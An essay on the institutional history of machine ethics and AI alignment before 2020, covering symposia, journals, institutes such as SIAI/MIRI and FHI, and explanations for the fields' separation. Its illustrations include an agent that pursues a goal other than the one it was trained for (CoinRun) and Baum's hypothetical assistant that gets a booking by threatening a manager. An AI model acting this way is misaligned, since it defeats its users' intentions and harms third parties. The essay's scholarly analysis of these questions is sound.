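# Where machine ethics and AI alignment researchers worked and published before 2020

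## The two fields and three explanations for their separation

Machine ethics is research on building machines that follow, represent or reason with ethical principles. AI alignment is research on making AI systems, above all very capable ones, pursue what people intend or value. The fields are closely related, but before 2020 their researchers seldom used each other's work. Machine ethics developed in university departments, academic symposia and journals, while alignment developed in independent institutes that issued their own reports, and on blogs and forums. Three possible reasons for the separation are the researchers' training, their academic standing, and peer review, in which other specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it.

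### What each field studies

In one example of machine ethics research from the mid-2000s, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and their colleague Chris Armen tested whether a program could learn the principle governing cases on which ethicists already agreed. In each case, a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind. The researchers scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. This scheme allowed 18 cases. The program learned a rule from four of them, and the rule gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14. Roughly, the rule is to challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any harm or a severe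 loss of benefit.

This was a very small domain, and the team chose biomedical ethics partly because experts agree more there than elsewhere. But the program could display its rule as a justification, which is what most machine ethicists wanted. The philosopher James Moor called this kind of machine an explicit ethical agent. He contrasted it with an implicit ethical agent, such as a safe autopilot (*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2026). The autopilot's designers have made it behave acceptably without giving it any principles to apply.

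Alignment starts from a different worry, which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described in 1960. He warned that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the modern safety field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote that machines far more intelligent than people could end human life.

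The research questions can look much more modest than that. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on the game and then moved the coin. The agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still run and jump well, but it had learned a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The reward was already correct, so specifying it better would not have fixed the problem. The experiment came after 2019, but in that year Evan Hubinger and colleagues had set out the theoretical question of whether a system that develops its own goal during training will have the goal its trainers specified.

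Ethical theory doesn't help with the coin example, because nobody doubts what the agent ought to do. The whole difficulty is giving it that goal. In the patient example, the hard part is working out which action is right and why.

Both fields differ from AI ethics, the wider study of AI's social and moral effects, which covers topics such as bias, privacy and work. A bank's biased credit-scoring model is a problem for AI ethics even if nobody wants the model to reason about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes machine ethics as ethics with machines as its subjects, whereas most of AI ethics concerns the human use of machines as objects. It adds that the early literature often left unclear whether machine ethics was part of AI ethics or all of it. The entry treats technical safety work, "sometimes called 'alignment'", as closely related to AI ethics but distinct from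 it. A study that finds AI ethics and AI safety far apart therefore does not measure the distance between machine ethics and alignment.

### A boundary still in dispute

Researchers have not agreed on the boundary between machine ethics and AI alignment. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a position paper for a Norwegian AI symposium, Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) complain that people often use the two names interchangeably. They define machine ethics as embedding ethical theories in AI, and alignment as ensuring that AI behaves as humans intend. They say machine ethicists draw on moral philosophy, such as utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. Alignment researchers who need a source of values tend to use political philosophy, looking for principles that people with different moral views could all accept, or for fair ways to combine many people's preferences. The paper also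 describes alignment as the more pessimistic field about what AI will bring.

The alignment work that Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe is mostly recent, so their description needs some care when applied to the years before 2020. Their main normative source is a 2020 article by Iason Gabriel, and their main technical example is the use of human ratings to train language models. Their definitions fit the earlier period better than their account of where alignment researchers get their values.

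They also find overlap. Machine ethicists have long distinguished top-down systems, which receive their norms before they start operating, from bottom-up systems, which learn what matters from their surroundings. Bottom-up machine ethics now relies heavily on machine learning, and this is where it overlaps with alignment research. In the alignment literature, Ji and colleagues list "ethicality" as one of alignment's four objectives, alongside robustness, interpretability and controllability.

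Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, go further and doubt whether the fields fundamentally disagree. Alignment researchers do not think of themselves as designing artificial moral agents, machines that take moral considerations into account when they act, but a machine ethicist would consider a machine aligned with human values to be one. Slavkovik is an author of both papers, so they are not independent opinions.

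Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, also calls the boundaries vague and uses thought experiments to clarify them. In one, philosophers have discovered the correct moral theory and engineers have built it into household robots. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, but it never returns because the theory tells it to dig wells for the world's poorest people instead. The robot is perfectly ethical but has not done what its owners intended. In another, an assistant program books the anniversary dinner its owner asked for, but may have done so by threatening the restaurant's shift manager. If it did, the owner got the intended result by the wrong means. For Baum, machine ethics addresses how a system reaches its results. The system should act for the right reasons, not just happen to produce acceptable outcomes.

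Writers on alignment have described the relationship between the two fields in still other ways. *MoralityGym* (2026), which presents a benchmark for moral behaviour in learning agents, defines the two fields side by side. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) treats building artificial moral agents as one possible way to achieve alignment, but judges it unrealistic and adds that an autonomous moral agent might not share human values. *Safetywashing* (2024) mentions a scheme that divides value alignment into machine ethics and control, but lists it among distinctions that do little to show whether machine ethics is worth pursuing as safety research. A machine ethicist can therefore regard alignment as one route to a moral machine, while an alignment researcher can regard machine ethics as a branch of alignment. Because the fields overlap this much, their earlier lack of contact needs explaining.

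### How research becomes public

The two fields also published through different channels, each with its own gatekeepers, pace and rewards. The times below are typical, and individual cases vary a good deal.

| Route | Who selects | Usual time | Credit in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium (a small meeting on one theme) | The organisers, often with a small committee | About half a year from the call for papers to the meeting | Some, and more in computer science than in philosophy |
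| Journal | An editor, advised by outside specialists | Several months to two years | High everywhere, and the main currency in philosophy |
| Edited book | The editors, who often invite authors; the publisher may consult reviewers | One to three years | Moderate, usually below a journal article |
| Technical report | The institute that issues it | Days or weeks once the text is ready | Little |
| Preprint (a paper on a public server) | Moderators, who check topic and basic form | Days | Little in itself, though it shows who had an idea first |
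| Blog or forum post | The author; on a forum, readers vote and moderators may step in afterwards | Minutes | As a rule, none |

Computer scientists also publish at large annual conferences with full peer review, and their departments often value a conference paper as highly as a journal article. A philosophy department may give the same paper little weight. This complicates collaboration between the two disciplines, since a venue that helps one researcher may not help the other.

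Labels such as "technical report" can mislead readers about how papers were selected. AAAI (2005), the main American scientific society for AI, issued the papers from its machine ethics symposium under a technical report number, although organisers had selected them. A report from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) needed only the institute's own approval. Authors can also use more than one route, and many post a preprint and send the same text to a journal on the same day. Some keep revising the preprint. Ji and colleagues reached a fourth version of their survey within about four months and promised continual updates, which a printed journal article does not allow.

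Credit for journal articles matters most to people who hold or want a university post. A lecturer whose promotion depends on these articles has good reason to wait two years for one to be published. An employee of an independent institute gains much less from the same wait, and a writer on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discussed their ideas, could have expert comments by the evening. But the databases that scholars search for literature reviews cover journals and proceedings well and include hardly any forum posts, so a careful reviewer could follow the method correctly and still miss most of what the alignment forums produced.

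### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the training explanation, people write for the discipline that taught them. Graduate students in philosophy learn which authors to cite, which objections referees will raise and how long to spend on a definition. If training kept the fields apart, alignment researchers educated in philosophy should have crossed into machine ethics most easily, whether or not they held a university post.

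One difficulty with explaining the separation by training is that machine ethics was never purely philosophical. The program for the refusing patient used a standard machine learning technique, and an alignment researcher with a computer science degree would have found colleagues in the field. Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that alignment researchers avoid ethical theories because the theories are sophisticated, developed over years of reflection, and because philosophers disagree about which is right. Training accounts for the first reason but not the second, since a fully trained philosopher could see the disagreement just as well and also decide to avoid the theories.

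Another explanation is that academics reject or ignore outsiders because they lack standing. If so, a university post or an established co-author should help. The effect should be strongest where the people selecting papers can see the author's name, as symposium organisers and book editors usually can, and weaker where reviewers read anonymous manuscripts. Even after anonymous review, readers may ignore a published paper from an institute they have never heard of.

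Training and standing are hard to distinguish as explanations because the same people tend to have both. Bostrom had a doctorate in philosophy and a post at Oxford, so either could equally explain any success he had in academic venues. Better test cases would be a researcher with no relevant degree who wrote with an established co-author, or a trained philosopher who worked outside universities.

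The third explanation is that peer review kept alignment papers out of reviewed venues. The wait, the formatting and the pages of background that an outside reader needs may have deterred researchers from submitting, or reviewers may have rejected their papers. If researchers were deterred, there should be few submissions, and researchers who hardly ever used the process should have complained about it. If reviewers rejected the work, there should be rejected manuscripts, and alignment papers should have been accepted more often where review was light.

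The explanations also differ in whether they can explain why each field overlooked the other. Peer review at machine ethics venues might explain why machine ethicists rarely encountered alignment work, but it cannot explain why alignment researchers made so little use of machine ethics, which was available in published journals and books. A lack of standing could likewise explain only why machine ethicists overlooked alignment work, since they were the ones with university posts, while differences in training could explain why both groups overlooked each other's work.

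Three rival explanations for the fields' separation are differences in subject matter, in the harms they feared, and in money. On feared harms, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) attributes the split between alignment and AI ethics partly to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is.

### Exclusion, self-selection and neglect

When a field's journals contain nothing by a certain group of researchers, there are three possible explanations. Exclusion means that the researchers submitted work and an editor, reviewer or organiser rejected it. Self-selection means that they never submitted any. Neglect means that they published work but the other field did not engage with it.

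A list of publications cannot show whether researchers were excluded from a venue or chose not to submit to it. Journals keep rejections confidential and few authors publicize them, so a shortage of known rejections is only weak evidence that there were none. An acceptance is more informative because it rules out a blanket ban at that venue, but it is not evidence about papers that were never submitted.

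The best evidence for self-selection is what researchers said about why they did not submit to journals. This evidence also needs some caution, because a person who expects rejection may prefer to call journals slow and pointless. In that case, the apparent choice not to submit is partly an indirect result of exclusion. Statements made at the time, before anyone had a reputation to defend, deserve more weight than later recollections.

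Missing citations are better evidence of neglect than a lack of joint papers, because two researchers can read each other's work closely for years without writing together. Training and standing could both produce neglect, but peer review could do so only indirectly, by keeping work out of the places where scholars look. If an alignment paper passed review and appeared in a machine ethics venue but still went unused, peer review was not the obstacle.

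## Where machine ethicists worked and published

Most machine ethicists between 2000 and 2019 were philosophers or computer scientists with university posts. They had no journal of their own, so they published in AI magazines, philosophy journals, robotics conferences and edited books. A small group of organisers connected much of the field by running its meetings and editing the special issues and books that followed. Reviewers assessed much of this work, but invitations and personal connections also influenced what was published.

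### The first papers and workshops

The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. Mitchell Waldrop seems to have used it first, in *AI Magazine* in 1987, according to an early version of Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*. Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality*, about virtuous robots in simulated games, followed in 1992. Few researchers built on Waldrop's article or Danielson's book until about 2000.

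In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. They doubted that a machine could follow utilitarianism to the letter, since it would have to work out every consequence of every action for everybody affected, for all time. In an interview published by Austria's defence ministry (BMLV, 2010), Allen later said that an AI journal had invited him to write an article. He was a philosopher of science and mind who had taken postgraduate courses in computer science, but he was not an ethicist, so he asked his colleague Varner, who was one, to join him. Allen doesn't name the journal in this passage, but the details fit the 2000 paper. A researcher outside a university would have been less likely to get the invitation or to have an ethicist for a colleague.

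The first regular meeting place was a workshop in Baden-Baden, a German spa town, at a large conference on systems research and cybernetics. George Lasker, who organised the conference, invited the consultant Iva Smit in 2002 to chair the workshop, which was on decision making in humans and in AI. Wendell Wallach of Yale University co-chaired it with her in several later years. Allen took part, as did Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher Steve Torrance and, from the alignment side, Nick Bostrom. The proceedings came out in Windsor, Ontario, in a series of volumes. Smit, Wallach and Baker edited the second, *Cognitive, emotive and ethical aspects of decision making* (2003). The third contained Catriona Kennedy's *Agents for Trustworthy Ethical Assistance* (2004).

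These volumes had little prestige in either philosophy or computer science. The workshop mattered more for who came, because six of the people just named also wrote papers for the 2005 symposium in Arlington, Virginia, the field's best-known early meeting.

Roboticists had meanwhile started their own discussion in Italy. The first international symposium on roboethics took place at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004, according to its closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004). Scuola di Robotica, a robotics education body in Genoa, organised it with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a pontifical institute of theology. The organisers announced the event at a press conference in the Italian Senate, so they evidently wanted a public audience as well as an academic one.

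Roboethics is mainly applied ethics for the people who design and use robots. It overlaps with machine ethics only where researchers ask what ethical rules the robot itself should follow. Counting all roboethics work as machine ethics would overstate the field's size.

### The 2005 symposium

The Andersons and Chris Armen, whose program for the refusing patient is described in the previous section, chaired the AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics. It was one of eight symposia that AAAI held at the same time in an Arlington hotel from 4 to 6 November 2005. The others covered subjects such as the semantic web and AI in the care of old people.

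A grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had helped to prepare it. The award record, NSF's *SGER* (2005), shows $110,631 going to Michael Anderson's university, Hartford, for January 2005 to December 2006. The three investigators, all university staff, promised two prototype programs, a position paper, a website and a symposium "tentatively planned for fall 2005". The grant came from the Small Grants for Exploratory Research scheme, under which the foundation's own staff could approve a risky idea without sending it to outside reviewers. Machine ethics therefore got some of its first funding without ordinary peer review.

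The proceedings contain 19 papers and a preface. The organisers wrote two of the papers, one by all three on programming ethical theories and one by Susan Anderson on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Among the other papers that AAAI lists, some are about what machine ethics was and whether it made sense, while others are about the legal status of non-biological machines or the paradoxes of social robots. Several describe methods a programmer might use. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, picked out four of these: a program that learns how to weigh competing duties, a way of mechanising deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), a neural network that evaluates ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through past cases.

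Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, described a household robot that would act to maximise human well-being. It would use two networks of probabilities, one for the user's health and one for the safety of the home, to choose the action with the highest expected benefit. The first version would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter. It would learn to mop when nobody was likely to walk through, to avoid causing falls. If the user seemed to be having a heart attack, it would call an ambulance and offer aspirin. Cloos had not built the robot, and the paper worked out some parts of the plan in detail and left others for later versions.

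Most authors whose employers are known worked at universities. James Moor taught philosophy at Dartmouth, Marcello Guarini at Windsor and Thomas Powers at Delaware. Selmer Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas were at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Bruce McLaren was at Carnegie Mellon, and Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki were at Hokkaido University. Smit worked for a consulting firm, and Paul Bello, who wrote with Bringsjord and Arkoudas, worked for the US Air Force's research laboratory. Cloos gave only a street address in Stockton, California, and a personal email account.

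The organisers accepted Cloos's paper anyway, so they did not require a university affiliation. This is only one case, but it counts against the strongest version of the standing explanation. Cloos had also written the kind of paper the organisers would expect, one that answers objections to utilitarian machines from Allen, Varner and Zinser's 2000 article and from the organisers' own 2004 workshop paper. An outsider who knew the literature could get a paper accepted, at least when the field was new and its literature could be read in a week or two.

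AAAI's published abstract for the symposium already separates machine ethics from the ethics of how people use computers. It also links fear of intelligent machines to the machines' lack of any ethical dimension. Alignment researchers had a similar worry, but the organisers' remedy was different, since they hoped to calm the fear by giving machines ethics.

Later machine ethicists treat the Arlington meeting as their field's starting point. Marija Slavkovik, who was not there, wrote in AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) that much of the field's work goes back to the discussions at that meeting. This is a slight simplification because the Baden-Baden workshops came earlier, but the Arlington papers reached journals and books much more quickly than the papers from those workshops.

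### From the symposium into journals and books

Within nine months of the symposium, *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a reviewed magazine for AI researchers and engineers, devoted most of its July/August 2006 issue to machine ethics. The Andersons were the guest editors. The theme section had eight articles, all by people who had written for the symposium. Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote the first article and Moor the second. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) developed their symposium paper on deontic logic in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*. Authors revised their work between the symposium and the special issue. Moor (2006), for instance, merged two kinds of ethical machine that his symposium version had kept separate.

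Philosophy and ethics journals published the rest. *Ethics and Information Technology* had already printed two papers back to back in 2005, one by Allen, Smit and Wallach and one by Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University. *Minds and Machines*, a journal for the philosophy of AI, published the Andersons' ten-page report on the symposium in 2007. *AI and Society* published revised versions of at least two symposium papers, one by Susan Anderson on Asimov and one by Wallach, Allen and Smit on top-down and bottom-up methods. Each journal had its own editor and reviewers, so the symposium's organisers did not make all the decisions about what was published.

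The first widely read book was *Moral Machines* by Wallach and Allen (Oxford University Press, 2009). In a later talk for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Wallach called it an early attempt to map the new field. Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' anthology *Machine Ethics* in 2011. A philosopher or computer scientist new to the subject in 2012 could find both books in a good university library and learn from them who the main authors were.

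The same authors deliberately avoided the most dramatic questions. In 2006, Allen and colleagues said they were not futurists and assured readers that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate humanity. They wanted to discuss the next steps from existing technology, such as driverless trains and a credit card computer that had refused to let Allen buy petrol. Michael Anderson explained in an interview, which Anderson, Anderson and colleagues published as *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), that other researchers had dismissed machine ethics as science fiction, so the Andersons limited themselves to immediate, practical problems in the hope of persuading them.

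Anderson was speaking some fifteen years later, but the 2006 article has the same defensive tone, which supports the recollection. Machine ethicists with secure posts were worried about their standing, so papers about superintelligent machines would have been awkward to include, even if a well-known philosopher had written them. Anxiety about status seems to have been one cause of what looks like a disagreement about subject matter.

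### The Andersons' project, step by step

The Andersons' own work shows how a project moved along this route. Their symposium paper with Armen described programs for two ethical theories. The simpler one followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each possible action, it took every person affected and multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from −2 to +2) by how long it would last and how probable it was:

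Total net pleasure = sum over persons of (intensity × duration × probability)

A mild pleasure (+1) lasting two days, with a 50% chance of happening, would therefore add 1 to the total. The program recommended the action with the highest total. The Andersons considered this a good start but an inadequate theory, because it could sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's approach, in which several duties apply at once and any of them may give way to a stronger one. Ross had no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, so the medical program, MedEthEx, learned one from cases.

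| Year | Publication | Who selected it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | "Towards Machine Ethics", at an AAAI workshop on agent organizations | Organisers of a workshop on a different theme |
| 2005 | Paper on two ethical theories, at the machine ethics symposium | A symposium that the Andersons and Armen chaired |
| 2005 | "MedEthEx", at the parallel symposium on elder care | A symposium that Timothy Bickmore chaired |
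| 2006 | A prototype of MedEthEx, at a conference on applications of AI | The conference's programme committee |
| 2006 | "An Approach to Computing Ethics", in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* | The magazine, in an issue that the Andersons guest-edited |
| 2007 | "Machine Ethics", in *AI Magazine* | The magazine's editors |
| 2010 | "Robot Be Good", in *Scientific American* | The magazine's editors |
| 2011 | The anthology *Machine Ethics* | The Andersons as editors, and Cambridge University Press |

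The Andersons helped with selection at three of these eight steps. That does not mean they approved their own work without scrutiny, because guest editors do not usually judge their own submissions and university presses send proposals to outside readers. At the other five steps, people with no evident stake in machine ethics made the choice, beginning with the 2004 workshop, whose theme was how to organise groups of software agents. The Andersons got their MedEthEx paper into the elder care symposium, for example, by presenting MedEthEx as a medical adviser that had ethics as a feature. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the paper beside work on walking frames and telehealth.

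The later articles were for wider audiences. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) introduced the field to AI researchers in general, using their learning program as the example. They called machine ethics inherently interdisciplinary and asked AI researchers and ethicists to respect each other's expertise. Their earlier work helped them place later work. When *Scientific American* published *Robot Be Good* in 2010, it introduced them as organisers of the first international symposium on machine ethics, with a book forthcoming from Cambridge.

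An alignment researcher could have copied some of this by building a working program in a narrow field and presenting it first at somebody else's workshop. This did not require a philosophy degree, but it took several years of work on versions of the same idea. It also required a problem small enough to program, which few alignment researchers had at the time.

### Robots and the military

Robotics had larger conferences than machine ethics, and a professional society that could make ethics a regular part of them. The Sanremo symposium led to a proposal for a technical committee on roboethics within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). According to Veruggio's *Roboethics* (2010), ICRA, the main international conference on robotics and automation, featured the subject prominently at its 2005 meeting in Barcelona. *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* (Scheutz and Crowell,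 2007), presented at an ICRA workshop two years later, discussed the social effects of autonomous robots.

The European robotics research network EURON also held a working meeting in Genoa in February and March 2006. Gianmarco Veruggio's *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* describes the results, which included an overview of the ethical problems that humanoid robots would raise. That December the *International Review of Information Ethics* published an issue on robots. It included an article by Sullins and *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), which presented roboethics as a new part of applied ethics. Veruggio and Operto both worked at Scuola di Robotica, which was not a university department, but Veruggio was an established roboticist and the people in charge of ICRA knew him.

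Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the best-known project in this branch that was machine ethics in the strict sense. With money from the US Army, he designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, software that checks each attack a robot proposes before the weapon can fire. The checks use constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which the robot can follow without understanding why killing civilians is wrong. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks none of the prohibitions and at least one rule obliges it to act. The governor then looks for the weapon and firing position that should do the least harm to civilians.

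Arkin first issued the work in 2007 as a Georgia Tech technical report. In 2008 parts of it appeared at a conference on human-robot interaction and, less predictably, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, where some people concerned with superintelligent machines also spoke. CRC Press, a technical publisher, published the full account in 2009 as *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The 2007 report was unreviewed, like the reports that independent alignment institutes used. This did Arkin no visible harm, presumably because Arkin was a senior professor and reviewed versions followed within a year.

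*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey 2008), another military report that led to a book, examined the risks and ethics of such robots for the US Office of Naval Research. In 2012 the same three researchers edited *Robot Ethics*, an anthology from MIT Press. Armed forces had a practical reason to pay for machine ethics, and the researchers they paid could turn their reports into academic books.

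### How scattered the literature became

After 2011 the field held more meetings, and different people organised them. ISPR's *Call* (2012) invited philosophers, AI scientists and robotics engineers to "The Machine Question", a symposium in Birmingham that July, held as part of Alan Turing's centenary celebrations. The call's editors, Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance, worked in a department of communication and two departments of computer science. The philosophy journal *Topoi* published an issue on machine ethics in 2013. AAAI's *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016) included papers on the ethics of a dialogue program and the automatic writing of stories with a moral. That year's meeting on machine ethics and machine law also included lawyers. *Proceedings MEML 2016* (2016) has papers on whether robots are property and on autonomous weapons, alongside papers on programming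 a moral code.

Two surveys from 2020 covered nearly the same subject in journals with few readers in common. For *ACM Computing Surveys*, a leading computer science journal, Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed attempts to implement machine ethics. Of the 50 systems they covered, 28 relied on deontology (ethics based on duties and rules), consequentialism (ethics based on outcomes) or a combination of the two. José-Antonio Cervantes and colleagues surveyed artificial moral agents for *Science and Engineering Ethics*, whose readers are mostly ethicists and engineers interested in professional conduct.

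Papers on the systems themselves were just as dispersed. At a British robotics conference in 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues presented a robot that tried to stop another robot from falling into a hole. In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues published a paper in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* on a method for proving that an autonomous system makes the ethical choice. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin's method for teaching ethical behaviour to learning agents appeared at the main AAAI conference in 2018. Anyone following the field had to read work in robotics, formal verification and machine learning, as well as several philosophy journals.

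Machine ethics publications were scattered, which helps explain why alignment researchers made so little use of them. The books and the 2006 special issue were easy to find, but the later technical work was not, and someone who read only *Moral Machines* would have missed most of the working systems. Machine ethicists had the same problem with one another's work. Philosophers wrote about machines that nobody could yet build, computer scientists built machines with very simple ethics, and each group tended to publish where its own departments would give credit. Differences in training divided machine ethicists even though they shared symposia and anthologies, so such differences probably also affected their relations with alignment researchers.

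### Gaps in the record

The number of papers submitted to the 2005 symposium is unknown, so its acceptance rate cannot be calculated. The organisers turned down a paper on superintelligent machines by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and offered a poster instead. The proceedings do not mention this, and it is known only from Hibbard's complaint in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*.

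Informal exchange is even harder to trace. According to AIhub, people go to symposia, unlike conferences, to talk with each other and not only to listen. The most important conversation at Arlington or Baden-Baden may have happened over dinner. A participant list can show that Bostrom and the Andersons took part in the same series of workshops, but not whether they talked or even attended in the same year.

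Reference lists are better evidence of reading, though authors cite papers they have barely opened and leave out many they have read. *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, the abstract of a talk at the 2016 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, addresses the matter directly. It says that AI researchers and scholars in fields such as machine ethics and risk analysis commonly work in silos, seldom know much about each other's progress, and often repeat each other's work. The abstract offers no data, and the speaker had a reason to stress the problem, since the talk went on to recommend more spending and coordination. Still, it describes groups that didn't know each other's work more than groups that shut each other out.

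### Machine ethics venues in 2025 and 2026

Machine ethics still has no large annual conference of its own. Since 2018, some of its technical work has gone to the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which AAAI runs with the Association for Computing Machinery. In 2021, AIES had a separate machine ethics session, with papers on agents that learn to follow changing moral rules and on planning within moral communities. Some other work goes to national meetings, such as the Norwegian AI symposium for which Vishwanath and Slavkovik wrote their 2025 position paper.

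The clearest recent successor to the Arlington symposium was a workshop at AAAI's main conference in Singapore on 26 January 2026. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, say that the 2005 meeting "kick-started" the field in computer science and that a new generation needed a similar event. They received 23 submissions and accepted 11 after peer review. Ten of these are in the proceedings, which CEUR, a free online series, published eight days after the workshop. The eleventh is missing because its authors did not attend.

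Seven of the eight organisers listed only academic or company affiliations. The eighth, Hiroshi Yamakawa, listed both the University of Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese organisation. The programme included papers on both the formal verification of ethical reasoning and value alignment. Elizaveta Tennant, one of the two invited speakers, spoke about training language models to adopt moral goals. She was finishing a doctorate at University College London while working as a student researcher at Google DeepMind.

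## Where alignment researchers worked and published

Before about 2015, most alignment research came from one small American charity, one institute at Oxford University, and people who discussed the subject with them online. They published much of it themselves, on websites, mailing lists and blogs. Then other universities and AI companies set up alignment teams, which submitted papers to the large machine learning conferences. The common view that machine ethicists wrote for journals and alignment researchers wrote for blogs therefore fits 2000 to 2014 better than 2015 to 2019. It never fully fit Oxford, whose researchers published on alignment in some of the same journals as machine ethicists.

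### The institutions

| Institution | Founded | Legal form and university tie | Usual output before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAI, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | US charity, no university tie | Web documents, technical reports, forum posts, a few conference papers |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Part of Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy | Books, journal articles and technical reports; later, conference papers |
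| DeepMind | 2010 | London company, owned by Google since 2014 | Conference papers, preprints, blog posts |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Research centre at Cambridge University | Workshops, reports and articles on many kinds of risk |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | US charity, no university tie | Conferences, research grants, open letters |
| OpenAI | 2015 | US non-profit, with a profit-making subsidiary from 2019 | Conference papers, preprints, blog posts |
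| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Research centre at the University of California, Berkeley | Conference papers |

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SIAI, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In late 2012 the charity sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. It also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). At about the same time, it moved from what MIRI called "movement-building" to technical research.

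Private donors paid for nearly all of this work. MIRI took in roughly $1.6 million in 2015, of which $167,000 came from grants. In 2016 it had seven technical researchers, whose jobs depended on whether donors found their work useful. Some donors asked about academic publications. One commenter on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post said there was little evidence of good research and bet $1,000 that a large funder's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable than its last. The commenter lost, and the money went to MIRI.

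Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with money from James Martin, a writer on computing, and it relied on a philosophy faculty for administration. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and job candidates had to satisfy outside faculty members on the appointment panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters.

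Few of those were about alignment. The European Union funded the institute's first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI became a core subject only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Still, FHI and SIAI had similar worries about AI and shared some collaborators, but they published in very different places. Subject matter can't explain that difference. Their employers' demands probably explain part of it, although the two groups also had different training.

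The other institutions came later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped to set up CSER and became its first executive director. Alignment was only one of CSER's interests, and its listed reports include several on climate change. FLI mostly organized meetings and funded research. It held conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from its first round of grants. FLI also gave applicants a guide to possible research questions that drew on MIRI's technical agenda, so an unreviewed document from a charity could influence what university researchers proposed to study.

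### Web documents and mailing lists, 2000 to 2005

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of SIAI's first long work on alignment for comment on 18 April 2001, with a mailing-list post called *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and released version 1.0 on 15 June after several more drafts. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for advanced systems that benefit people and do not harm them, including systems that had improved far beyond human ability. Designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard would fail as the system improved.

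The document runs to nearly 280 pages. It opens with praise from two sympathetic readers, Ben Goertzel and Eric Drexler, and includes a long list of answers to questions from mailing lists. The appendix on relevant literature is less than two pages long and is divided into nonfiction, web pages, fiction and video. A journal editor would have asked for heavy cuts and much more discussion of earlier research.

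*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised part of this theory, proposing that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In the introduction, dated May 2004, Yudkowsky wrote, partly as a joke, that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight". He later added a note that it had taken two days. Authors who published on their own websites could correct a text within the week.

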